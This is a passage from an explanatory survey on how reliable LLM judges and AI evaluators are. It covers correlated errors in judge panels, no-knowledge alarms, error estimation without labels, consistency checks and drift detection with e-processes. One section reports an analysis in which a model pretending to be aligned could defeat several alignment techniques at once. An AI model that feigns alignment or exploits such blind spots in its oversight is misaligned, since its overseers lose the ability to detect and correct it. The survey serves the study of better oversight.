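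Smaller groups can still fail together on multiple-choice questions. Fifteen models all missed the same 6 of 200 questions on MMLU-Pro, a hard test, and the nine judges on MNLI also had joint failures with only three labels to choose from. Most LLM judges also choose from a few verdicts, such as pass or fail, so a low all-wrong rate on a large panel may show only that at least one judge guessed correctly.

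A whole panel of models can also miss a question because the question is flawed. Manrique and colleagues examined the five questions that all 15 of their models missed. One referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed point of legal doctrine. The correct answer to the other two was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a specific option instead. Researchers therefore need to read the questions that a whole panel misses before treating them as evidence of a shared blind spot.

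### When a panel is still worth having

Before most of these measurements were made, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families. According to *Nine Judges*, such panels did better than single large judges across six datasets. *Nine Judges* describes this result as consistent with its own findings because, by its account, the earlier study compared panels with an average judge rather than the best one.

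The paper's reported gain from using a panel depends heavily on which judge the panel is compared with. On MNLI, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, which was 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5% but almost no better than the best judge. A team needs labeled examples to find out which judge is best, and the best judge can change with the task. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing a poor judge when a team has no labels.

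Panels commonly disappoint because some members are less accurate than others. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate than the best member on a mix of easier tests and 10 points less accurate on a harder test, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

The result changed when the voting models were about equally accurate. Chen compared votes among three such models with votes among three answers from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. The three-model vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due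 to chance.

Giving all members of a panel the same information can also limit what the panel adds. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested three-model panels on 200 radiology questions. All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when they worked from memory and on 6.5% when they all received the same passage from a reference site, even though the passages made individual models slightly more accurate on average. The difference is too small to show that sharing a passage caused more joint errors, but it evidently didn't remove them.

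### Which kinds of diversity predict less shared failure

Choosing judges from different companies is the simplest way to try to get independent errors, but it helps only slightly. In *Nine Judges*, the two pairs of judges from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44 on MNLI, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three pairs with the most correlated errors all combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Chen also found small differences in correlation, with 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on the easier mix, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder test.

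A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven, even though those groups could include judges from the same family. Picking the best judge from each family seems to have selected models that fail on the same hard items, which fits the link between accuracy and similarity in the 2025 studies.

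Differences in what models write about are not a reliable guide either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how different the texts were in two ways. One was distance in meaning, according to a standard text-embedding model. The other used file compression, on the principle that two texts with common patterns take up less space when a program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x and C(xy) that of both texts joined, the distance is

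(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance between two texts that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,900 together is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.75. Two models can seem alike merely because they use similar characters in similar proportions. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each text, repeated the calculation and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts explained. The remainder reflects the order in which a model arranges its text.

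They then tested whether this measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, controlling for chance agreement, the models' accuracy and the distance in meaning. On all ten, pairs of models that differed more in compression shared fewer errors. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Distance in meaning had almost no relationship with shared errors when they controlled only for accuracy. The chance-adjusted rate of shared errors was 0.167 in the fifth of pairs most similar in compression and 0.086 in the fifth that differed most.

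A team could use this to shortlist judges before paying for labels, since the compression measure needs only samples of each model's writing. But a rank correlation of about 0.2 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The relationship was clear on only four of the ten benchmarks when each was analyzed separately. Tieman and Markou studied pairs of models that answered questions, so whether a panel of judges chosen this way would vote more accurately remains untested.

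Testing candidates on labelled examples from the actual task is more direct. In *Nine Judges*, the estimated effective number stabilised after about 200 to 300 items. Estimating how often all the judges are wrong together takes far more labels when that rate is small, because at 5% a sample of 200 contains only about ten such items. By the formula, finding less similar judges, so that the correlation among nine of them fell from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5.

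### Shared failure across alignment techniques

The same question arises for methods that make AI systems safe in the first place. Developers often rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates why independence matters. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten, the same rate as a single safeguard, if they always failed in the same circumstances.

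Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model with a reward model based on people's ratings, a second version uses ratings from an AI system, and weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker one's labels. By their analysis, five conditions threaten all three:

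- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training generalises in a dangerous way to new situations.

The fourth condition applies most directly to AI evaluators. All three techniques depend on the assumption that a supervisor can recognise good work it couldn't have produced, so a developer that used all three would still be relying on that one assumption.

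Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. Dung and Mai expect AI debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a judge, to expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations, may fail against such a model but should work under most of the conditions that could make debate fail. If developers can make the two work together, the pair would leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered.

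Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning about how each technique works, not by observing failures, and they call their analysis exploratory. They give no correlations that a developer could put into the formula for independent safeguards. They also leave out monitoring, which they consider a promising additional layer because it differs so much from the training techniques they compared.

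## What can be checked when no correct answers are known?

Many evaluators grade work for which nobody has the correct answers, but a team can still learn something about their accuracy from their verdicts. It can prove from disagreements alone that a panel of judges has made at least a certain number of errors. If it also assumes something about how errors arise, it can estimate each judge's error rate. It can also alter a case in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes.

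### Errors that disagreement proves

Suppose two judges each give a yes-or-no grade to the same 100 answers and disagree on 30 of them. Exactly one judge is wrong about each of those 30, so the two make at least 30 errors between them. Two judges with 90% accuracy would make only 20 errors in total, so at least one of these judges is less than 90% accurate.

If two judges disagree on d of n items and are both wrong on s of the others, their total number of errors is

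e₁ + e₂ = d + 2s

If each item has only one correct answer, at least one of two judges is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on d of n items, they make at least d errors between them, so they can't both have an accuracy above 1 − d/(2n). With 30 disagreements in 100 items, that limit is 85%.

If two judges mark the same 100 answers right or wrong and disagree on only 12, they may have made as few as 12 errors between them. Both could be 90% accurate, so the verdicts don't justify an alarm. But both judges could also be wrong on all 88 other answers, making 188 errors in 200 verdicts, and the pattern of agreement would be the same.

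Overall accuracy is often too weak a requirement, because a judge that passes everything meets it whenever most answers are right. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, therefore require each judge to be right about more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. The number of wrong answers is unknown, so their method tries every possible number. For each, it looks for counts of correct and incorrect verdicts that fit both the requirement and the totals each judge reported. It raises an alarm if every possible number fails this test.

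A judge's totals rule out many combinations of wrong answers, correct flags and correct passes. Suppose a judge grades ten answers, flags four as wrong and passes six. The judge can't have made three correct flags and one correct pass if seven of the answers were wrong. One correct pass means that the other five passed answers were wrong, which leaves only two wrong answers to flag. Seeing the totals reduces the possible combinations of these three numbers from 286 to 35. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to any number of labels and treats it as integer linear programming, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities.

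For two judges giving yes-or-no grades, the search reduces to comparing how many of the n answers each judge flags as wrong. A judge that flags few answers can meet the accuracy requirement only if few are wrong, and one that flags many only if many are wrong. If both judges must be right more than a fraction t of the time on correct answers and on wrong ones, they cannot both meet the requirement when their numbers of flags differ by (1 − t)n or more.

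### Three language models grade a fourth

Corrada-Emmanuel and his co-authors tested the alarm on three language models that had graded 281 answers by Google's PaLM 2 to arithmetic problems. 237 of the answers were wrong. The accuracies in the table follow from the researchers' published counts, but the alarm uses only the number of flags.

| Grader | Answers flagged as wrong | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers |
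|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 89% | 48% |

With a requirement of 50%, the alarm sounds when two graders' flags differ by at least 141. Mistral and GPT-4 differed by 207, which triggered the alarm, and both were in fact below 50% on one kind of answer. Mistral and Claude differed by only 119, so the alarm did not sound, even though Mistral had missed 89% of the wrong answers.

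Mistral flagged 27 answers, so it could have caught more than half of the wrong ones only if there were fewer than 54. Anyone who knew that PaLM 2 had made at least 54 mistakes could therefore have identified Mistral as faulty without a second grader. The same check would not have exposed GPT-4, because it flagged 234 answers, almost exactly as many as a perfect grader would have, although 23 of those answers were right.

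### What "no false positives" means

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) states in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that such alarms have no false positives. An alarm follows from arithmetic rather than a statistical estimate, so when it sounds, at least one judge has failed the requirement. It doesn't identify which judge failed, because that can depend on the unknown answer key.

The guarantee covers only the items in the test. Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time in the long run will disagree on 18 of 100 items on average. In about a quarter of such tests, they will disagree on more than 20, which triggers an alarm set at 90% accuracy. The alarm is correct, because at least one judge got fewer than 90 items right in that test. But a team that replaced the judge would be reacting to bad luck.

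The guarantee also assumes that every item has a correct answer. In MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people and language models compare pairs of chatbot answers, human experts agree about 80% of the time. If each item has a right answer, two experts who disagree on a fifth of yes-or-no items can't both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build answer keys from experts' votes should report this kind of limit, which is more informative than the agreement rate alone.

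Finally, the program has to do the arithmetic correctly. Corrada-Emmanuel's main example uses 25 MT-Bench comparisons. A panel of the benchmark's authors preferred the first answer 5 times, preferred the second 10 times and called a tie 10 times. GPT-4 gave the same verdicts 4, 18 and 3 times. He reports that an alarm would sound for any required accuracy above 46%.

The published counts don't support that figure. If GPT-4's own verdicts were the answer key, GPT-4 would be right every time, and the panel would be right on 3 of 4 first-answer items, 10 of 18 second-answer items and all 3 ties. Both graders would exceed 50% on every label, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off. Judging by the totals alone, the alarm is justified only if the required accuracy is at least two thirds. Measured against human experts' votes, GPT-4 was right on one of seven ties, so a correctly calculated alarm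 set at 50% would have missed a serious failure.

Comparing judges' verdicts item by item can reveal problems that comparing their totals would miss. Corrada-Emmanuel describes two judges that each prefer the first answer on ten of 20 items and call the other ten ties, but never agree on an item. Their totals are identical, but at most one judge can be right on each item, so they can't both be right more than half the time.

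### Estimating error rates from agreement

Statistical models can go further than the alarm and estimate each judge's accuracy, but they must make assumptions about how the judges err. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for medical records, where several observers may record the same detail differently and nobody knows the true value.

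The method gives each judge a table of error rates, such as how often it passes a wrong answer. If p(c) is the overall frequency of label c, and eⱼ(y | c) is the probability that judge j gives verdict y when the true label is c, then

P(c | verdicts) ∝ p(c) · e₁(y₁ | c) · e₂(y₂ | c) · … · eⱼ(yⱼ | c)

A program can start by treating the majority verdicts as true and calculating each judge's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to estimate the probability of each label for each item, giving more weight to the judges that seem reliable. It recalculates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change.

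Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judges are conditionally independent. Once the true label of an item is fixed, one judge's mistake must not make another judge's mistake more likely. Three judges are enough to show why this assumption is so useful. Suppose each judge i is right with probability pᵢ, whatever the true label, and let xᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. If judges i and j agree on a share aᵢⱼ of the items, independence implies

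2aᵢⱼ − 1 = xᵢxⱼ

There are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so the rates determine the accuracies. For the first judge,

x₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

The table applies this to two panels.

| Panel | Agreement (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | True accuracies | Estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent judges | 74%, 66%, 62% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
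| Two identical judges and one independent judge | 100%, 66%, 66% | 70%, 70%, 90% | 100%, 100%, 66% |

For the first panel, the formula recovers every judge's accuracy exactly. In the second, two judges make exactly the same mistakes, so they always agree, and the formula gives both an estimated accuracy of 100%. The best judge on the panel gets the lowest estimate because it often disagrees with those two. A team that weighted votes by these estimates would ignore its most accurate judge.

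Even when the judges' errors are independent, two sets of accuracies fit the same agreement rates. Because the formula gives only the square of x₁, the first panel's accuracies could also be 10%, 20% and 30%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues derive an exact formula for three independent judges whose accuracy differs between labels, and it also gives two solutions. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge of whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong.

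They also point out that the exact solution can return impossible values when its assumption is false. In the simplified formula, agreement rates of 90%, 90% and 80% would give the first judge an accuracy of 102%. This warning isn't dependable, since the two identical judges in the table produced no impossible value. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also count irrational numbers as a warning, because accuracy on a finite test must be a ratio of whole numbers. But even judges with independent errors will rarely fit the equations exactly on a finite test, so we should expect irrational estimates from a sound panel too.

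### Modelling the shared influence

*CARE*, which treats scores as a mixture of quality and hidden confounders, replaces conditional independence with a weaker assumption. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which Zhao and colleagues show can be written as S − L. Most entries of S are zero, and the others represent direct links between particular judges. L represents the hidden factors.

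CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD is for continuous scores and takes the strongest factor in L as quality. CARE-Tensor is for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It uses S to sort the judges into three groups linked only through the hidden factors, then compares the groups much as the formula above compares three judges. In its basic form, each item has four possible states instead of two, because it can be good or bad and the confounder can be present or absent.

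Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small models on six datasets with human labels. The labels in CivilComments record whether a comment is toxic, and those in the other five record which of two texts is better or safer.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
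| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid and Skene's method did better than a majority vote on three datasets but 15 points worse on two. Shared errors may not fully explain those two results, because MACE, another older method that models each judge's noise separately, was more accurate than a majority vote on both.

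CARE-Tensor was more accurate than a majority vote on all six datasets, by 3 to 21 points. CARE-SVD was less accurate on three, by as much as 8 points, so modelling confounders doesn't always help. A team without labels couldn't tell that it had picked the wrong version. The largest reported reduction in error, 26.8%, was measured against a majority vote on a dataset with numerical scores. Against a simple average of the same scores, the reduction was about 9%.

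The hidden factors can also suggest what the judges are responding to. On reviews of machine-learning papers, one hidden factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which suggests that length was swaying many judges together. On PKU-Safer, the strongest such correlation was only 0.12. Zhao and colleagues caution that these correlations help with interpretation but don't establish a cause.

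### Changes that should not affect the verdict

A team with only one judge can compare that judge's verdicts with one another. For instance, when a judge picks the better of two answers, its choice shouldn't depend on which one comes first. Suppose swapping the order changes the judge's choice for 30 of 100 pairs. If one answer in each pair is better, the judge was wrong once on each of those 30 pairs, so at least 30 of its 200 verdicts are wrong and its accuracy over both orders is at most 85%. The same limit applies to the average accuracy of two judges that disagree on 30 of 100 items.

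Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put such tests in a general form, where if a set of inputs satisfies a relation P, the correct answers must satisfy a relation Q. When a model's answers to such inputs violate Q, at least one of them must be wrong, but the violation doesn't show which.

Consistency checks can find mistakes in an evaluator that is better at the task than the person checking it. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level and scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to a position without pawns or castling, so the score should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, equivalent boards got scores more than 0.25 apart in 0.6% of cases. In a separate comparison, a search designed to find inconsistent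 positions found up to nine times as many severe inconsistencies as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random tests may therefore be a poor guide to how often an evaluator fails on cases chosen by an adversary.

A check can also require one decision to be at least as strict as another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 real defendants and on altered versions of their criminal records. For 78 defendants, the model denied bail on one record but granted it on a worse one. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong in each case, even if nobody knows which.

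Repeating the same input measures how much inconsistency is only random variation between runs. When Fluri and colleagues reworded forecasting questions, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies. Removing one kind of inconsistency may leave others in place. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of questions with badly mismatched probabilities for an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share with large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. These rates are for models from 2023, but a judge tuned to pass one consistency test still needs to be checked with the others.

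### Safety judges across languages and rewordings

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six safety judges this way for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. GPT-4o mini answered 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 requests involving violence, crime or other overt harms. The researchers translated every request and answer from English into five other languages. They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria, including whether the answer was safe, helpful and explained.

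Judges were generally more consistent about overt harms than about advice. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi version of an advice answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English version, which lacked it too. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, unless the translation changed something important.

The rewritten answers are weaker evidence, because some of the rewrites could legitimately change a verdict. The instructions asked for versions that were more cautious, more enthusiastic or left the evaluation implicit. On whether an answer gave an explanation, the six judges scored between 0.63 and 0.97 across languages but only 0.24 to 0.47 across rewrites, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A shortened answer may explain less, which probably accounts for part of this difference. Before treating a changed verdict as an error, someone has to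 check that the new text deserves the same verdict as the old one.

### Why high agreement can mean little

On the safety of the advice answers, Cohere's Command A gave the same verdict across languages 98.67% of the time. Its score on the chance-corrected scale was only 0.09. The scale is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and Dₑ is the rate that would result from shuffling all the verdicts at random.

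Raw agreement and α diverge when nearly every verdict is the same. Suppose a judge sees the same 1,000 answers in English and in French and labels ten unsafe in each language, with no answer labelled unsafe in both. Its verdicts match on 980 answers, so raw agreement is 98%. Random labelling at the same rate would also produce about 98% agreement (0.99² + 0.01²), so α is about zero. The flagged answers are the ones that matter, but all the matches come from answers the judge passes in both languages.

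Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the opposite pattern for Claude Haiku 4.5, which agreed with itself only 80% of the time on the same criterion but had an α of 0.58. The model used both labels often, so its verdicts were less likely to match by chance.

A low α doesn't prove that a judge is bad either. Command A's two figures imply that it labelled less than 1% of the advice answers unsafe, or about a dozen across all six languages, so a few different verdicts could have changed its α substantially. A test with more unsafe answers would give a clearer result than either statistic can.

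### A consistent evaluator can still be wrong

GPT-4o mini, which had also written the advice answers, gave them all the same safety verdict in every language. Its raw agreement was 100%, and α was undefined because its verdicts never varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the same answers unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. For a company whose policy forbids that advice, GPT-4o mini would be wrong about most of the answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would be closer to the standard even though it was less consistent. A program that printed "safe" for every input would also pass any translation or paraphrase test.

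A judge can be consistently wrong even when its verdicts vary. If it prefers longer answers, swapping the order of the answers won't expose the bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Padding an answer with empty sentences would expose it, but only if someone suspects that length matters and writes that test.

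## How can a changed judge be told apart from a changed system?

Consistency tests examine a judge's verdicts at one point in time. A team that runs a product for months also has to interpret changes in its scores. Suppose a judge scores a chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, and the average falls from 0.80 in March to 0.74 in April. A reading is true quality plus error, so

change in average score = change in average quality + change in average error

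The team knows only the left-hand side, which is −0.06. The chatbot may have got worse by 0.06, or the judge may have become stricter by 0.06 while the chatbot stayed the same. Or the chatbot may have got worse by 0.10 while the judge became more lenient by 0.04. A steady average doesn't rule out a change either, since a decline in the chatbot and a more lenient judge can cancel out.

### Watching the distribution of scores

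A distribution contains more information than an average, so a team might monitor how often its judge gives each score. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes a rule of this kind. Qualixar OS is software that assembles teams of AI agents and uses panels of judges to accept or reject their work. It compares each judge's current distribution of scores, P, with a reference distribution from an earlier period, P₀, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

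JSD = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P ‖ M)

Here M is the average of the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no scores in common. If the result exceeds 0.877, the software suspends the judge from voting. If at least half the judges exceed this threshold at once, the software resets their reference distributions using a held-out evaluation set.

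The rule treats every shift in a judge's scores as a fault in the judge, but the scores also depend on the agents' work. If the agents improved a great deal, every judge's score distribution would shift, and the software would recalibrate judges that had not changed. A judge can also change without shifting its distribution. For example, it may pass 80% of answers both before and after an update, but pass different answers.

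Bhardwaj doesn't give the base of the logarithm in the divergence formula. With natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.693, so it could never reach the alarm threshold of 0.877. With base 2, the maximum is 1, but exceeding the threshold requires the two distributions to overlap by less than about 12%. If a judge went from passing 98% of answers to passing 2%, the divergence would be only 0.86.

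Bhardwaj attributes the figure to an earlier framework for monitoring agents. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate that framework's formulas and give the divergence a range of 0 to 1, which implies base 2. They also define Θ, the symbol that Qualixar OS uses for its threshold, as something quite different:

Θ = 0.35C + 0.25(1 − D) + 0.20/(1 + E) + 0.20S

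This is a reliability index for an agent, in which C is average compliance with rules, D is average drift, E is the number of violations and S is resilience under stress. The divergence makes up only 40% of D, and a higher Θ means a more reliable agent. The shared symbol suggests that a value of the index may have been reused as a limit on the divergence, though neither paper confirms this.

With a lower threshold, the alarm would sound, but it still wouldn't show whether the judge or the agents had changed. Bhardwaj also acknowledges that the reference distribution may be biased if the judge was behaving abnormally when the software recorded it.

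### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A team that is watching the right quantity still has to decide when a shift is too large to be chance. A z-test divides the difference between the recent average and the baseline by its standard error. At the usual 5% level, it raises an alarm when the result is beyond about ±1.96. If nothing has changed, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but a team that tests a fresh sample every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵²).

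Many dashboards test far more often, using a window of recent readings that moves forward by one reading each time. Successive windows share most of their readings, so each new test adds less risk than an independent one would, but the risk still accumulates. For the same reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues object to certifying an agent with a test whose stopping rule is fixed in advance. The test's guarantee no longer holds once a team watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good.

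Li measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms, using simulated streams built from real judge scores. Each stream included 240 readings from a judge that never changed, and Li ran a z-test at the 5% level after every new reading. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small deviations instead of testing each window separately. The detector that Xie and colleagues used to illustrate detection delay was of this kind. To detect a fall, let xₙ be the latest reading, μ₀ the normal average and k a small allowance. Then

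Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + μ₀ − xₙ − k)

and the alarm sounds when Sₙ reaches a threshold h. While nothing changes, each reading lowers the total by k on average, and the total can't fall below zero, so a run of good readings doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alarm. In the chatbot example, μ₀ is 0.80, and k could be 0.03, half the shift that the team wants to catch. After the average falls to 0.74, each reading adds 0.03 on average, and a threshold of 1.5 takes about 50 readings to reach. A second sum with the signs reversed detects rises.

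The Page–Hinkley test uses the same idea, but its usual version replaces μ₀ with the average of all the readings so far. The team doesn't need to know the normal average in advance, but the running average gradually absorbs the change, so a slow drift may never produce a large enough total.

Both tests need a threshold that matches the noise in the readings, and teams usually set it by running the test on data from a period when nothing changed. That calibration applies only to streams of similar length, because ordinary noise will eventually push a cumulative sum to any threshold if the test runs long enough.

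### Evidence that stays valid at every check

An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to finish with more than 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would expect to finish with more than 1.

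In general, when nothing has changed, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). A team can therefore check the evidence after every reading and stop whenever it likes without weakening the guarantee. The readings don't have to be independent or normally distributed, as long as the expected value of the next one, given everything so far, stays at the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues use an e-process to certify the reliability of groups of agents, whose failures are often correlated. Its measured error rate never exceeded 4.71%, whatever size of bet they allowed.

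### Rescoring fixed items with human labels

An e-process shows that some average has changed, but to identify the cause, a team needs an average that only one cause can affect. Li's solution is an anchor set of human-scored items, with fixed items and labels, that the team sets aside before monitoring starts. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. A new release of the chatbot can't affect these scores, because the anchors contain no new answers. If the scores shift by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

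Let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the human label, both from 0 to 1. The method converts the gap between them to the same range:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A value of 0.50 means the judge and the label agree, and a lower value means the judge was stricter. The baseline g₀ is the original judge's average gap over the whole set. It doesn't have to be 0.50, so a judge that has always been generous doesn't trigger an alarm.

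To detect a stricter judge, each rescored anchor multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. A second e-process, with g − g₀ in the brackets, detects a more lenient judge. (Li's description of the two directions has them the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) The team must choose λ before it sees the new gap, or the bet would not be fair. Li sets it to roughly the average of the past deviations divided by the average of their squares, with an upper limit that prevents the evidence from becoming negative.

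For example, suppose the baseline is 0.50, the bet stays at 1, and every gap after an update is 0.40. The judge now scores 0.2 lower than people do. Each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1 + (0.50 − 0.40), or 1.10. The evidence starts at 1 and reaches 19.2 after 31 anchors and 21.1 after 32, so it passes a threshold of 20 at the 32nd. If the judge rescores an anchor after every five ordinary items, this takes 160 ordinary items.

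Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, which slows the growth. If they alternated between 0.20 and 0.60, the average would still be 0.40, but the evidence would take 37 anchors to pass 20. If they alternated between 0.40 and 0.60, the average would equal the baseline, and the evidence would slowly shrink because each pair of anchors would multiply it by 1.10 × 0.90, or 0.99.

The thresholds are higher than 20 because the method runs several e-processes at once. One of Li's datasets has scores for five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and each quality needs two e-processes, one for each direction. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 10%, each of the ten has a threshold of 100. An e-process that is multiplied by 1.10 at each anchor reaches that threshold after 49 anchors.

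### The guard window and the three verdicts

The anchors run alongside Li's product monitor, in which a strong judge scores a sample of the items that a cheap judge has scored. A product alarm sounds when there is enough evidence that the strong judge's average for some quality and topic has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. The alarm can also sound because the strong judge has become stricter, so the method waits for W more items, a period called the guard window, before it decides the cause.

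| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Before the product alarm, or up to W items after it | Judge |
| Yes | Never, or more than W items after it | System |

Suppose the product alarm sounds at item 600 and the anchor alarm at item 700. With a window of 50 items, the verdict is "system" and the team starts looking for a fault in the chatbot, whereas a window of 150 gives the verdict "judge". When the judge has become stricter, the verdict is wrong only if the product alarm sounds more than W items before the anchor alarm. A wider window makes this error less likely, but the team must wait longer before acting on a real decline in the product.

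If both the product and the judge have changed, Li's method is meant to return the verdict "judge". The product alarm relies on a judge that the team no longer trusts, so the method leaves any decline in the product unconfirmed until someone sets a new baseline for the judge.

### Results on two real judge changes

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, all with human ratings. The strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on nearly every quality, by at most 0.072. In the other, Li kept the model but told it to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt, which lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.23. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. After every five items, the judge rescored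 one of 200 anchors.

The table compares three detectors on the same anchor readings over 60 runs, with results for HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second. An alarm before item 300 doesn't count as a detection.

| Detector | False alarms on stable streams | New version detected | Strict prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
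| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test reacted fastest, but 16 of its 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR came before the judge changed. The Page–Hinkley test, with a threshold calibrated on 60 stable streams, kept false alarms down but missed most of the version changes. The e-process detected more of these changes and needed no stable streams for calibration.

Li reports that the method detected the version change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. The table gives 97% for HelpSteer2, or 58 of 60, so two of the 60 alarms probably came before the change and were false. Detection was slow, with a median delay of about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. None of these runs got a "system" verdict, but partly because the product monitor checks only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

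The strict prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores that the product monitor tracked. The next table shows how many of 120 runs got the verdict "judge". In half of the runs, the product had got worse as well.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| 150 items | 102 | 119 |
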